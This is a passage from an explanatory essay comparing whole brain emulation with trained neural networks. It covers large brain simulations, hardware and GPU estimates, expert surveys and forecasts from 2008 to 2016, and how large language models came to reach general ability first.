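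Two further omissions rule out the Fudan model as an emulation. It had no plasticity, so it could not learn. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also did not store information about individual synapses, which is where a brain keeps most of what it has learned.

### Mouse cortex on Fugaku, and plans for JUPITER

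In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, made with the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, and run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had 9 million neurons in 86 connected regions. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes how the model divides neurons into many compartments and tracks the voltage and flow of ions in them. Markram had wanted this kind of detail, and the simulation had about 300 times as many cells as the 2015 column.

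According to ScienceBlog's *A Virtual Mouse Brain Lights Up a New Frontier*, the data came from two of the Allen Institute's public collections. One records the shapes and electrical behaviour of individual cells. The other maps the paths of axons between regions, which researchers traced by injecting dyes and viruses into mice. This map shows which regions connect but not which cells do, as with the Fudan model.

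Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity in a mouse cortex, according to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*. The simulated cortex was in a resting state, with no task to perform, so the run tested the software and the computer more than it tested the model. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that a model could run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong. He thought simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain were now technically possible, but making them realistic would take far more experimental data.

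The human cortex has about 1,800 times as many neurons as this model. If each neuron needed the same amount of computation, simulating the human cortex in real time would take 57,000 times the computing power of the mouse run. If that run used the whole of Fugaku, which can reach 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the human cortex would need about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^22 FLOP/s for a whole brain at this level of detail, which looks about right.

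Markus Diesmann's group at Forschungszentrum Jülich has been preparing a cortex-sized simulation for JUPITER, the centre's new supercomputer. The centre's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers* describes the machine as the most powerful in Europe. Futurism reported that the team had shown that a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on it. That network size comes from an extrapolation by Golosio and colleagues, including Diesmann. Their largest actual run simulated 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion connections on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy.

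To estimate what a larger machine could hold, they had four GPUs build their shares of a huge network as though thousands of other GPUs were building the rest. This measures the network's memory use and setup time, but not how fast the simulation would be, because the four GPUs never ran the network. The neurons were simple and randomly connected, with 11,250 inputs each.

The same software has run a more lifelike but much smaller model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. The model ran 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs. No cortex-sized run on JUPITER seems to have followed by December 2026. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes a brain project that has run on the machine. It used 4,096 of JUPITER's processors to train a neural network to recognise patterns of cells in images of 21 donated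 brains.

### The 2008 hardware dates against real machines

On the roadmap's faster trend, supercomputers would reach 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for a spiking model of the human brain, in 2019. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached that speed in 2022, so the forecast was off by three years, a small error for one made 11 years ahead.

The roadmap's price forecast was much less accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom projected that $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that opened in 2024, reaches 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million. At that price, $1 million buys about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than 1/300 of the amount projected for five years earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom's slower trend, based on ordinary computers, implied 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 2024, which is within a factor of two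 of the actual figure. On that trend, a computer powerful enough to emulate a human brain would cost $1 million in around 2040.

El Capitan also has less memory than the roadmap's estimate for a level 4 model, with about 5,400 terabytes instead of 8,000. It has more than enough computing power for the model.

The roadmap's dates depended on someone having an emulation to run, and no one had one. The Fudan team had enough hardware to simulate 86 billion simple neurons but had to guess nearly every connection, and a faster computer would not have helped them find out which guesses were right.

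Schons makes the same point with small animals. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, and the worm *C. elegans* has about 300. If computing power were the obstacle, someone would have produced a convincing digital worm decades ago. Researchers instead lack most of the measurements they need to set each neuron's parameters.

The roadmap had named computing power as one of the most likely limits. Instead, computers became fast enough while scanning and neuron models were still far behind, and meanwhile people working on other kinds of AI could use the same computers.

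### Why arithmetic is no longer the limit

A processor can only work on numbers that it has fetched from memory, and brain simulations fetch a great many numbers while doing very little with each. Suppose a human brain has 170 trillion synapses, that each takes 16 bytes to describe, and that the program updates all of them 10,000 times a second. The memory traffic is then:

170 × 10^12 synapses × 16 bytes × 10^4 updates a second = 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second

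Nvidia's H100, a GPU that AI companies bought in large numbers from 2023, can fetch about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second. Moving the data would take 9 million of them. The arithmetic is much lighter. A synapse model that includes short-term changes in strength needs about eight operations for each update:

170 × 10^12 synapses × 8 operations × 10^4 updates a second = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

An H100 can do 6.7 × 10^13 ordinary operations a second, so about 200,000 H100s would be enough for the arithmetic. But the processors in a machine built from these chips would spend around 98 percent of their time waiting for memory.

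Memory capacity, like memory speed, has fallen behind processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, 20 years later. Processing speed grew about 42,400-fold between the two, while memory capacity grew only 540-fold.

A program can avoid most of this traffic by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it, but the synapse still takes up memory between spikes. The spikes also arrive unpredictably, so the program has to fetch small pieces of data from scattered places in memory, which is slow.

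Communication between chips is the other limit. A neuron's spike has to reach thousands of other cells, many of them on other GPUs, in time for their next updates. Golosio and colleagues consider this the main bottleneck in large networks of point neurons. In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu and colleagues explain that a realistic brain makes it worse because some regions have many times more connections than others. A few GPUs therefore receive far more messages than the rest, which have to wait for them. The team halved the heaviest traffic by choosing more carefully which neurons to put on which GPU.

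Little of the Fudan run's time went on arithmetic. At 7 spikes a second, its synapses handled 3.3 × 10^14 signals for each second of brain time. Simulating that second took 65 seconds on 14,012 GPUs, so each GPU handled about 370 million signals a second. Processors of this kind can perform trillions of operations a second. The running time less than doubled when the firing rate more than quadrupled, which means much of that time did not depend on the number of spikes.

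Adding GPUs provides more memory but also requires more messages between them. Some engineers have instead designed chips that keep each neuron's data next to the circuits that use it and do nothing until a spike arrives. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention is Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 1,300 Hala Point systems would be needed to hold 170 trillion synapses.

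### How many GPUs one human brain would need

Estimates for running a human brain in real time range from about 10,000 to 200,000 GPUs. They treat neurons in almost the same way and differ mainly in how they treat synapses. Synapses account for 98 percent of the arithmetic if the program updates them at every step, even when every neuron has five compartments. All but the first estimate in the table assume H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

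| Assumptions | What sets the number | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest neurons, with GPUs near their advertised peak speed | arithmetic and memory | 20,000 |
| Five-compartment neurons, every synapse updated at every step | arithmetic, ignoring memory traffic | 200,000 |
| The same neurons with long-term plasticity, synapses updated only when spikes arrive | memory capacity | 40,000 |
| As above, but without the weakest synapses | memory capacity | 10,000 to 20,000 |

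The first estimate, from Schons, spreads 10^19 FLOP/s over 20,000 GPUs, so each must deliver 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. GPUs reach that speed only with special circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers at low precision. Trained networks consist mostly of such multiplications, but a brain simulation can hardly use these circuits because its connections are scattered. On the ordinary circuits of H100s, the same arithmetic would take about 150,000 GPUs.

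Zanichelli and colleagues make a similar assumption when they compare a human brain with Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s. They put its theoretical peak at over 10^20 FLOP/s, far more than the 1.4 × 10^19 needed to simulate five-compartment neurons and their synapses. Without the special circuits, the cluster reaches about 7 × 10^18, half of what is needed.

The third estimate looks more favourable because updating synapses only when spikes arrive removes nearly all of their arithmetic. A few thousand GPUs could then do the calculations. The number of GPUs depends instead on storing the synapses, which takes about 3.5 petabytes once each has the extra variables for long-term plasticity:

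3.5 × 10^15 bytes ÷ 80 × 10^9 bytes per GPU ≈ 44,000 GPUs

To get down to 10,000, the modeller has to delete most of the synapses. The strengths of real synapses vary widely, and many are so weak that removing them might make little difference. Nobody has tested this on a detailed model of a brain. Removing them would be risky in an upload of a particular person, because some of their memories may depend on weak synapses.

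Counting in GPUs also hides the effect of better chips. The newest hold 288 gigabytes each, so about 12,000 could store all 3.5 petabytes with no deletions. But every estimate in the table assumes that chips communicate without delay, and communication was the main thing that slowed the Fudan run. The estimates also leave out hormones, neuromodulators and glia, and dividing each neuron into hundreds of compartments would multiply the arithmetic needed for neurons.

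The Allen Institute suggested in May 2026 that emulating a human brain would take something like an entire data centre. AI companies already own data centres of that size, so a group with a finished emulation could plausibly find a computer to run it at or near human speed. The emulation would be an expensive worker, since renting 20,000 GPUs at a typical price of $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour.

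## How expert opinion on the order of arrival shifted, 2011 to 2016

Few people ever believed that emulation would come before other AI. Most who took the idea seriously belonged to a small circle that met at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the Singularity Summits, a series of American conferences on the future of AI, and argued online at the related sites *Overcoming Bias* and *LessWrong*. Even they disagreed about it well before the first large language models appeared in the late 2010s. By 2014 some were arguing that trying to emulate a brain would probably lead to another kind of AI first.

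### How common the belief was

According to the Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, speakers at one Summit described two main routes to AI. The AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel talked about designing it, while Sandberg, Kurzweil and the philosopher David Chalmers talked about emulating brains. People used the word "emulation" loosely. In the Institute's summary, Kurzweil argued that scientists would learn how the brain works and have computers fast enough to emulate it, whereas the Oxford roadmap was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary.

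In January 2011 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on machine intelligence. The programme lists Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who worked to promote emulation, and Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind and spoke about combining neuroscience with machine learning. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an informal poll of the participants, which 35 of them, or about 41 percent, completed. Of the 32 who answered a question about what the first human-level machine intelligence would be like, 8 chose whole brain emulation, 12 chose a machine substantially inspired by biology, and 12 chose a completely artificial one, very different from a brain.

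With so few answers, this result is statistically no different from an even split, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the participants were a self-selected group. But one would expect such a group to favour emulation, yet three quarters of those who answered expected something else. Several still saw emulation as an important sign of progress, naming an emulated dog, monkey or other mammal as a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years.

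In 2012 and 2013 the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey that reached people outside the circle. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of 17 options. Their 2016 paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reports the results.

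| Group | Replies | Response rate | Ticked whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | not given |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 46% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | not given |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 0% |
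| All | 170 | 31% | 29% |

About two thirds of the ticks for emulation came from the artificial general intelligence group, whose conferences Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted in Oxford. None came from the 100 most-cited authors, but only 29 of them replied, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. If five of the 100 had believed in emulation, a random 29 would have included none of them about one time in six. Still, the view was clearly rare among leading AI researchers.

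Müller and Bostrom did not ask which approach would succeed first, so a respondent who ticked emulation might have expected it to come first or only to produce useful knowledge along the way. Across all groups, 42 percent ticked "algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience", slightly more than the 40 percent who ticked artificial neural networks. Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups except on emulation, so the most-cited authors rejected emulation but apparently had no special objection to learning from the brain.

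Müller and Bostrom also published an older poll, taken at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Of the 89 people who answered one question, half thought it would be at least a century, if ever, before anyone understood the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. This is indirect evidence about emulation, which is meant to require less understanding of the brain.

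None of these polls sampled neuroscientists as a group. Hundreds of neuroscientists objected to the Human Brain Project in 2014 for several reasons, and some thought that even a large-scale simulation was premature. When Hanson spoke in New York in January 2016 about copied brains arriving in about a century, Splice Today's *Hanson* (2016) called the idea "contrarian".

### The Singularity Summit workshops

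Many in the circle hoped that emulation would come first, whether or not they expected it to. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried that a designed AI might become far more capable than people without sharing their values. An emulation would at least start with human motives. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported that in an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Summit, the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

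Emulation would not remove the need to make other AI safe. Anna Salamon said in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, that a world with emulations was "not a stable resting point", though emulations might help build safe AI. Fast emulated researchers could work on the safety problem for thousands of subjective years, but other emulations could use the same speed to build a dangerous AI.

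After the 2011 Summit, a two-day workshop considered whether anyone should try to make emulation arrive sooner. According to the Singularity Institute's short report on it, the participants gave humanity only about a 14 percent chance of a good outcome if an AI designed from scratch came first. Their best guess was still that humanity should not speed up the technologies emulation required. Their tiebreaker was that such a push would, if anything, cause superintelligent machines to arrive earlier, leaving less time to prepare.

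Later writers have also quoted an estimate from the workshop that neuromorphic AI had an 85 percent chance of arriving before emulation. This was the collective guess of one small group, and the organisers acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had collected opinions, so the reasoning behind the estimate is more useful than the number.

### How a push for uploads could produce something else

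Under the roadmap's plan, researchers would model neurons, synapses and small circuits long before they scanned a whole brain. They might have a good working model of a patch of cortex decades before they had one of a complete human brain.

If the cortex learns by a fairly general method, a working model of one patch would let engineers change parts of the method and find out which biological details it can do without. They could then put the method into a program of their own design and train it on whatever data they liked. They could finish before the upload project, using knowledge gained from it, because they wouldn't need to model the rest of the brain or find the correct settings for each synapse.

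Funding pressure makes this more likely, because a human brain scan would take years and cost a great deal, and its funders would want some return before it was finished. AI companies would be obvious customers for anything that looked like a learning rule.

One reply is that a wiring diagram need not reveal principles. The worm's complete connectome did not by itself explain how the worm behaves. The brain's wiring also evolved to suit the way biological neurons behave, so the same layout might be of little use with artificial ones. If this is right, better scanning helps emulation much more than it helps neuromorphic AI, and the risk comes mainly from research on neuron models and plasticity.

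But an emulation needs both kinds of research, so a project that aimed to finish one could not avoid the riskier kind.

Some critics doubted that good neuron models would help AI designers much either. They argued that understanding how a transistor works does not teach anyone how to write an intelligent program, and they saw no reason why a simulated neuron should be different. Others answered that evolution had adapted neurons for building intelligent systems, that the brain offers a working example of how to put them together, and that some parts of the brain are simpler than others and would be easier to imitate. This answer is fairly persuasive for circuits that handle sight or sound, where AI designers had already borrowed from the brain successfully, but it was a guess for reasoning and planning.

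The argument could hold even if engineers can copy a brain without understanding it, which is Hanson's main point. Partial copies might then teach AI designers nothing, but engineers could also gain understanding as a by-product. The conclusion depends on how soon that understanding would become useful, and nobody in 2011 had a way to measure that.

### Bostrom's comparison of the routes

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compared several routes to superhuman intelligence, including AI, emulation, biological enhancement of people, and links between brains and computers. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the book held that incremental progress could produce the technologies for emulation, very roughly by mid-century. Bostrom thought emulation needed no theoretical breakthrough, and he saw this as a strong reason to think it would eventually succeed.

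Emulation was unlikely to arrive surprisingly early because the necessary scanners and models plainly did not exist, so Bostrom ruled it out for the next decade or so. AI, by contrast, might need only the right idea, which someone could conceivably have at any time. Bostrom gave emulation some chance of being the quickest route. But he thought it fairly likely that AI would arrive first even if emulation advanced quickly, because partial emulations could lead to neuromorphic AI.

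In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that emulation technology would probably be able to produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before it could produce a faithful copy of a person. Even before that, he expected the work would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI". He still wrote that nobody knew which route would reach superintelligence first.

Bostrom disliked the prospect of neuromorphic AI because its makers could succeed without fully understanding what they had made. He compared this to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. He preferred AI worked out mathematically from first principles, since its designers would be more likely to know how it would behave. In a 2017 paper comparing neuromorphic AI, emulation and AI designed from scratch, Daniel Eth reports that Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the least safe of the three.

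The shift was clearer in experts' arguments than in their opinions about which would come first. The 2008 roadmap had already mentioned that emulation research might lead to AI first, without saying which was more likely. No survey put the same question to the same people twice, so there is no way to count how many changed their minds. In the 1990s Hanson had compared uploading with slow progress in AI, as though the two were separate projects. By 2014 Bostrom and others were treating progress on one as likely to speed up the other. A contributor to *LessWrong* went further in *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, proposing that emulations would probably be obsolete before they were possible.

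### Sandberg's model and the year 2064

Sandberg tried to put dates on emulation while allowing for uncertainty about each step. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used a method that draws a random value for every unknown, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results are spread. He made these assumptions:

| Unknown | Assumption |
|---|---|
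| Level of detail needed | centred on detailed electrophysiology (level 5 of the roadmap), varying by about one level |
| Budget for the computer | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | an S-shaped curve fitted to random samples of past data, so that growth eventually stops |
| Start of serious work on brain-scale scanning | some time in the next 30 years |
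| Time from then until scanning works | about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time from then until scans can become working models | much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

In each run, the hardware is ready when the budget buys enough computing power for the chosen level of detail. Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three requirements is ready:

*T*(emulation) = the latest of *T*(hardware), *T*(scanning) and *T*(neuroscience)

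Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. Only 2.4 percent of the emulations arrived before 2040. A quarter arrived before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080.

These percentages leave out the 20 percent of runs in which emulation never arrived because computers stopped improving before they were powerful enough. When those runs are included, the model's estimate of the chance of emulation is 40 percent by 2064 and 60 percent by 2080. So 2064 is the median date only if emulation arrives at all, and people who quote it as an even chance of emulation by that year overstate the result.

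In an appendix, Sandberg used older data on computing power and got an earlier median, 2059, even though this model was more pessimistic about whether emulation would ever arrive. The median counts only the runs in which it did. In 51 percent of runs it never arrived, so the chance of having emulation by 2059 was only about 25 percent.

The true chance should be lower still, because every run assumed that brains are computable and that somebody can work out how to turn a scan into a model. Sandberg said he could not estimate how likely these assumptions were to be false. He described the inputs as his own guesses and advised readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt". In the main version, hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of successful runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. With the older computing data, neuroscience came last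 in 51 percent, so the model gives little reason to believe that any one of the three was the real obstacle.

It contains no forecast for other AI, but the survey by Müller and Bostrom does. The median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040 among respondents overall and 2050 among the most-cited authors. Both are earlier than the 2064 date for emulation. The comparison is rough, since respondents could have counted an emulation as a machine intelligence, but it does not support the idea that emulation would come first.

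### Whether anyone should hurry

Sandberg's model also estimated how many emulations $1 million could pay for when the technology arrived. If hardware came last, it could pay for one at most. If scanning or neuroscience came last, computers might already have been fast enough for decades, and in a quarter of those runs of the model, $1 million would pay for several billion emulations or more. He was unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases, but in them the world would have almost no time to adjust.

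Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, explored this danger with Sandberg in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a paper from about the same time. They concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, since slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They suggested more tentatively that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them might be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

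Eckersley and Sandberg thought much of the remaining danger depended on computer security. Emulations could live and work under something like ordinary property rights if the owners of computers can keep control of them. But if attackers can easily steal computing time, they could run their own emulations, and the technology could upset the balance of power between countries. Eckersley and Sandberg leaned towards developing emulation openly, with shared code, but only if computers could be made reasonably secure.

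Eckersley and Sandberg's advice to move sooner seems to contradict the 2011 workshop's. But they were mainly asking what would happen once emulations existed, while the workshop's participants were also concerned about what the research might produce beforehand. If neuromorphic AI is likely to come first, hurrying emulation may not bring about the gradual transition that Eckersley and Sandberg wanted.

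A small fundraising appeal on *LessWrong* in 2014, *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, shows the same disagreement. The contributor had pledged $250 to OpenWorm, a project to build a digital model of the worm *C. elegans*, following Hanson's advice to advance cell models ahead of computing power so that emulation would arrive gradually. The contributor then added a note saying that funding the project might be a bad idea because of the neuromorphic argument. One reader replied that cell simulation would bring slow change and no sudden superintelligence. Another thought the effects were so hard to predict that the money would do more good elsewhere.

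## How trained networks reached general ability first, 2012 to 2026

While Bostrom and others were warning that emulation research might lead to some other kind of AI, trained networks were already advancing quickly without that research. Hanson had compared copying the brain's program with working out how to write one as good. People who train networks do neither, since they don't measure a brain or work from a theory of intelligence that specifies what the finished program should contain.

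In *Lena, or the road not taken* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin imagines a futurist in 2000 comparing routes to AI. Designing intelligence seemed to need several major conceptual breakthroughs, while brain mapping had a long but plausible plan to progress from worm to fly, fish, mouse and human. Belkin writes that researchers instead grew intelligence from data, using nearly the methods of 2000 on a far larger scale.

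### Setting connection strengths from data

A trained network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that set the strength of its connections. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Before training, the weights are random and the network's output is useless.

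To train a language model, a program splits ordinary text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives the network a passage, and the network calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The error, or loss, is:

*L* = −log *p*(the token that actually came next)

The loss is small if the network gave the right token a high probability. Backpropagation then works backwards through the formula and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The program moves every weight *w* slightly in the direction that reduces it:

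*w*(new) = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens. A network that has picked up some rules of grammar and facts of geography predicts text better than one that hasn't, so the weights move towards values that capture them, even though nobody programs them in.

Training removes the hardest part of each of Hanson's routes. An emulation needs the correct settings for trillions of individual synapses, which Sandberg and Bostrom considered the least understood part of interpreting a scan, whereas training can find any settings that work. Designing a program requires knowing how to do the task, but training requires only a way to score the result. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith wrote that training turns computing power and data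 into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make".

Training data was also much easier to get than a brain scan. Merkle estimated that even a stick-figure map of a human brain would take 10^17 bits. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or about 10^13 bits, one ten-thousandth as much. People had already written most of that text for other purposes.

Training a network on human text is arguably a kind of copying, but like a simulation, it copies only what human brains produce. That is enough for a machine that has to write a contract, but not for an upload.

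### From AlexNet to ChatGPT

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a network, so it is measured in FLOP, not FLOP/s. It grew about a billionfold in 13 years.

| System | Year | Main ability | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | recognising objects in photographs | about 5 × 10^17 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | playing Go | more than 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | many language tasks | 3.1 × 10^23 |
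| ChatGPT | 2022 | conversation on almost any subject | not published |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | language and images | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | language, images and reasoning | about 5 × 10^26 |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto for a contest in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per picture. AlexNet's guesses missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, and the runner-up's missed it 26.2 percent of the time. The team trained AlexNet in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. It went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times. Classifying a picture took roughly 1.4 × 10^9 operations, and learning from it took about three times as many:

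1.2 × 10^6 pictures × 90 × 1.4 × 10^9 operations × 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

AlexNet could only classify images, but it persuaded many researchers that larger networks and more data would beat hand-designed rules for vision. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) traced the effect through 123 milestone systems. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with improvements in chips. Afterwards it doubled about every six months, which raised growth over ten years from 64-fold to about a millionfold. Chips did not improve that fast, so most of the difference came from using more of them for longer. Forecasters such as Moravec and Hanson, who had followed the falling price of computing, had no reason to expect this faster growth.

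More computing did not by itself produce general ability. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the first systems to use more than 10^23 FLOP were two versions of the Go program AlphaGo, published in 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games against itself and played better than any human, but it could do nothing else. GPT-3 used about 1.5 times as much training compute, by one estimate that Sevilla and colleagues cite, and it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic. The difference came largely from the data. Text covers nearly everything people do, so a network gets better at predicting it by learning a little about many things.

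GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections:

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 parameters × 3 × 10^11 tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Earlier language models usually needed thousands of labelled examples and a new round of training for each task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 its tasks in plain text, usually with 10 to 100 examples, and did not change its weights. GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent of a set of trivia questions correctly from an instruction alone and 71.2 percent with examples. The second score matched or beat those of systems trained specially for those questions under the same conditions. GPT-3 still did poorly at some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

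Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters, and found that performance improved fairly smoothly with size. This weakened one of the best arguments for emulation. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom could say that emulation, unlike AI, had a measurable path to its goal. By 2020 AI companies could estimate how much a larger network would reduce the prediction error before paying to train it, though they still could not tell how low the error had to go for any particular ability to appear.

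GPT-3 surprised even people who expected AI to come before uploads. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had argued that AI designs would work across many fields with little adjustment for each. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote that he had meant this as a minimum, and that his own reaction to AlphaGo and GPT-3 suggested he had forgotten it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a successor to GPT-3 trained further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, in November 2022. OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's training compute, which was presumably between GPT-3's and the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that the dataset *Compute-intensive models* lists for GPT-4. ChatGPT was a smaller scientific step than GPT-3, but anyone could use it, and non-specialists began to argue about general-purpose AI too.

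Trained networks can now do work that takes a skilled person hours or longer. Citing measurements by the evaluation group METR, Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that these networks could do most tasks that take a person seconds, were moving through tasks that take hours, and were about to reach tasks that take a day.

Belkin, also writing in 2026, finds that these systems already match or exceed fictional uploads at many of the jobs the stories describe. He lists report writing, software development, translation and operating machines as work that AI is automating. Much of this is the kind of work Hanson expected uploads to do.

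### What came from neuroscience

The artificial neuron began as a simplified model of a real one. Convolution, the design behind AlexNet, also came from brain research. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Many of the cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the view, and similar cells covered the other parts. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with this structure, and Yann LeCun and others later trained such networks with backpropagation.

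A convolutional network uses the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This greatly reduces the number of weights it has to learn and helps it recognise an object wherever it appears. A brain can't share weights this way because it has separate cells for each part of the view, so even here engineers used a different mechanism to apply the brain's general idea.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, started with psychologists' experiments on animals. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed algorithms that learn from the difference between the reward a program predicted and the reward it received. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine cells in monkeys signal a similar difference, so in that case AI helped explain the brain. AlphaGo and ChatGPT depended on reinforcement learning.

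Other essential parts came mostly from outside neuroscience. Backpropagation is an application of calculus, and many neuroscientists doubt that brains could do it in the same form, because it sends precise corrections backwards through the connections. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer for machine translation, and GPT-3 and most large language models since have used this design. It lets the network draw directly on any earlier token in a passage. Its main practical advantage was that graphics chips, which were originally developed for video games, could process all the tokens of a training passage at once.

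Knowledge of the brain has therefore helped to build AI, but mostly in the past. The useful discoveries came from recordings of single cells and studies of behaviour, and most were decades old by 2012. None required a connectome or a large brain simulation. Less direct influence is harder to measure. Hinton, for example, kept working on neural networks through long periods when they worked badly, partly because the brain was proof that a network of simple units could be intelligent.

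This also makes it hard to judge the guess from the 2011 workshop that neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before emulation. The guess was right if any network of artificial neurons counts as neuromorphic. But the participants had worried that AI designers would use the cortex's learning method after emulation researchers discovered it, which didn't happen.

### The brain as a yardstick

Forecasters kept using estimates of the brain's computing power after most of them had stopped expecting anyone to copy a brain. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts on how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a person. He compared several methods, including Moravec's approach of scaling up from the retina and a calculation based on the physical limits of the brain's energy supply. He gave most weight to estimates of the computing power needed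 to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance. These suggested 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and saw less than a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 10^21. The fastest supercomputers could already do more than 10^15. He warned that this did not mean human-level AI was close, partly because training a network takes far more computing than running it. One image classifier needed about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

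His colleague Ajeya Cotra used such numbers to forecast when AI would transform the economy and society. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, estimated how large a network with the brain's abilities would have to be, how many training examples it would need, and how much computing the training would take. The amount of computing depended heavily on how long the network had to work before anyone could tell whether it had done well. If each example lasted a day instead of a second, training would take 86,400 times as much computing. She then estimated when somebody could afford it, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms.

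Cotra used several biological comparisons, one of which counted the computation in the brains of all animals over the whole of evolution. According to Epoch AI, she divided 90 percent of her probability among these comparisons and kept 10 percent for the possibility that they were all much too low. Her median date was about 2050.

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was wrong. The brain uses about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people take the computation comparison seriously only because they know less about it. In his view, a graph could show only how much computing would be available, while the date also depended on how much people knew about building AI and how much computing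 each level of knowledge would require.

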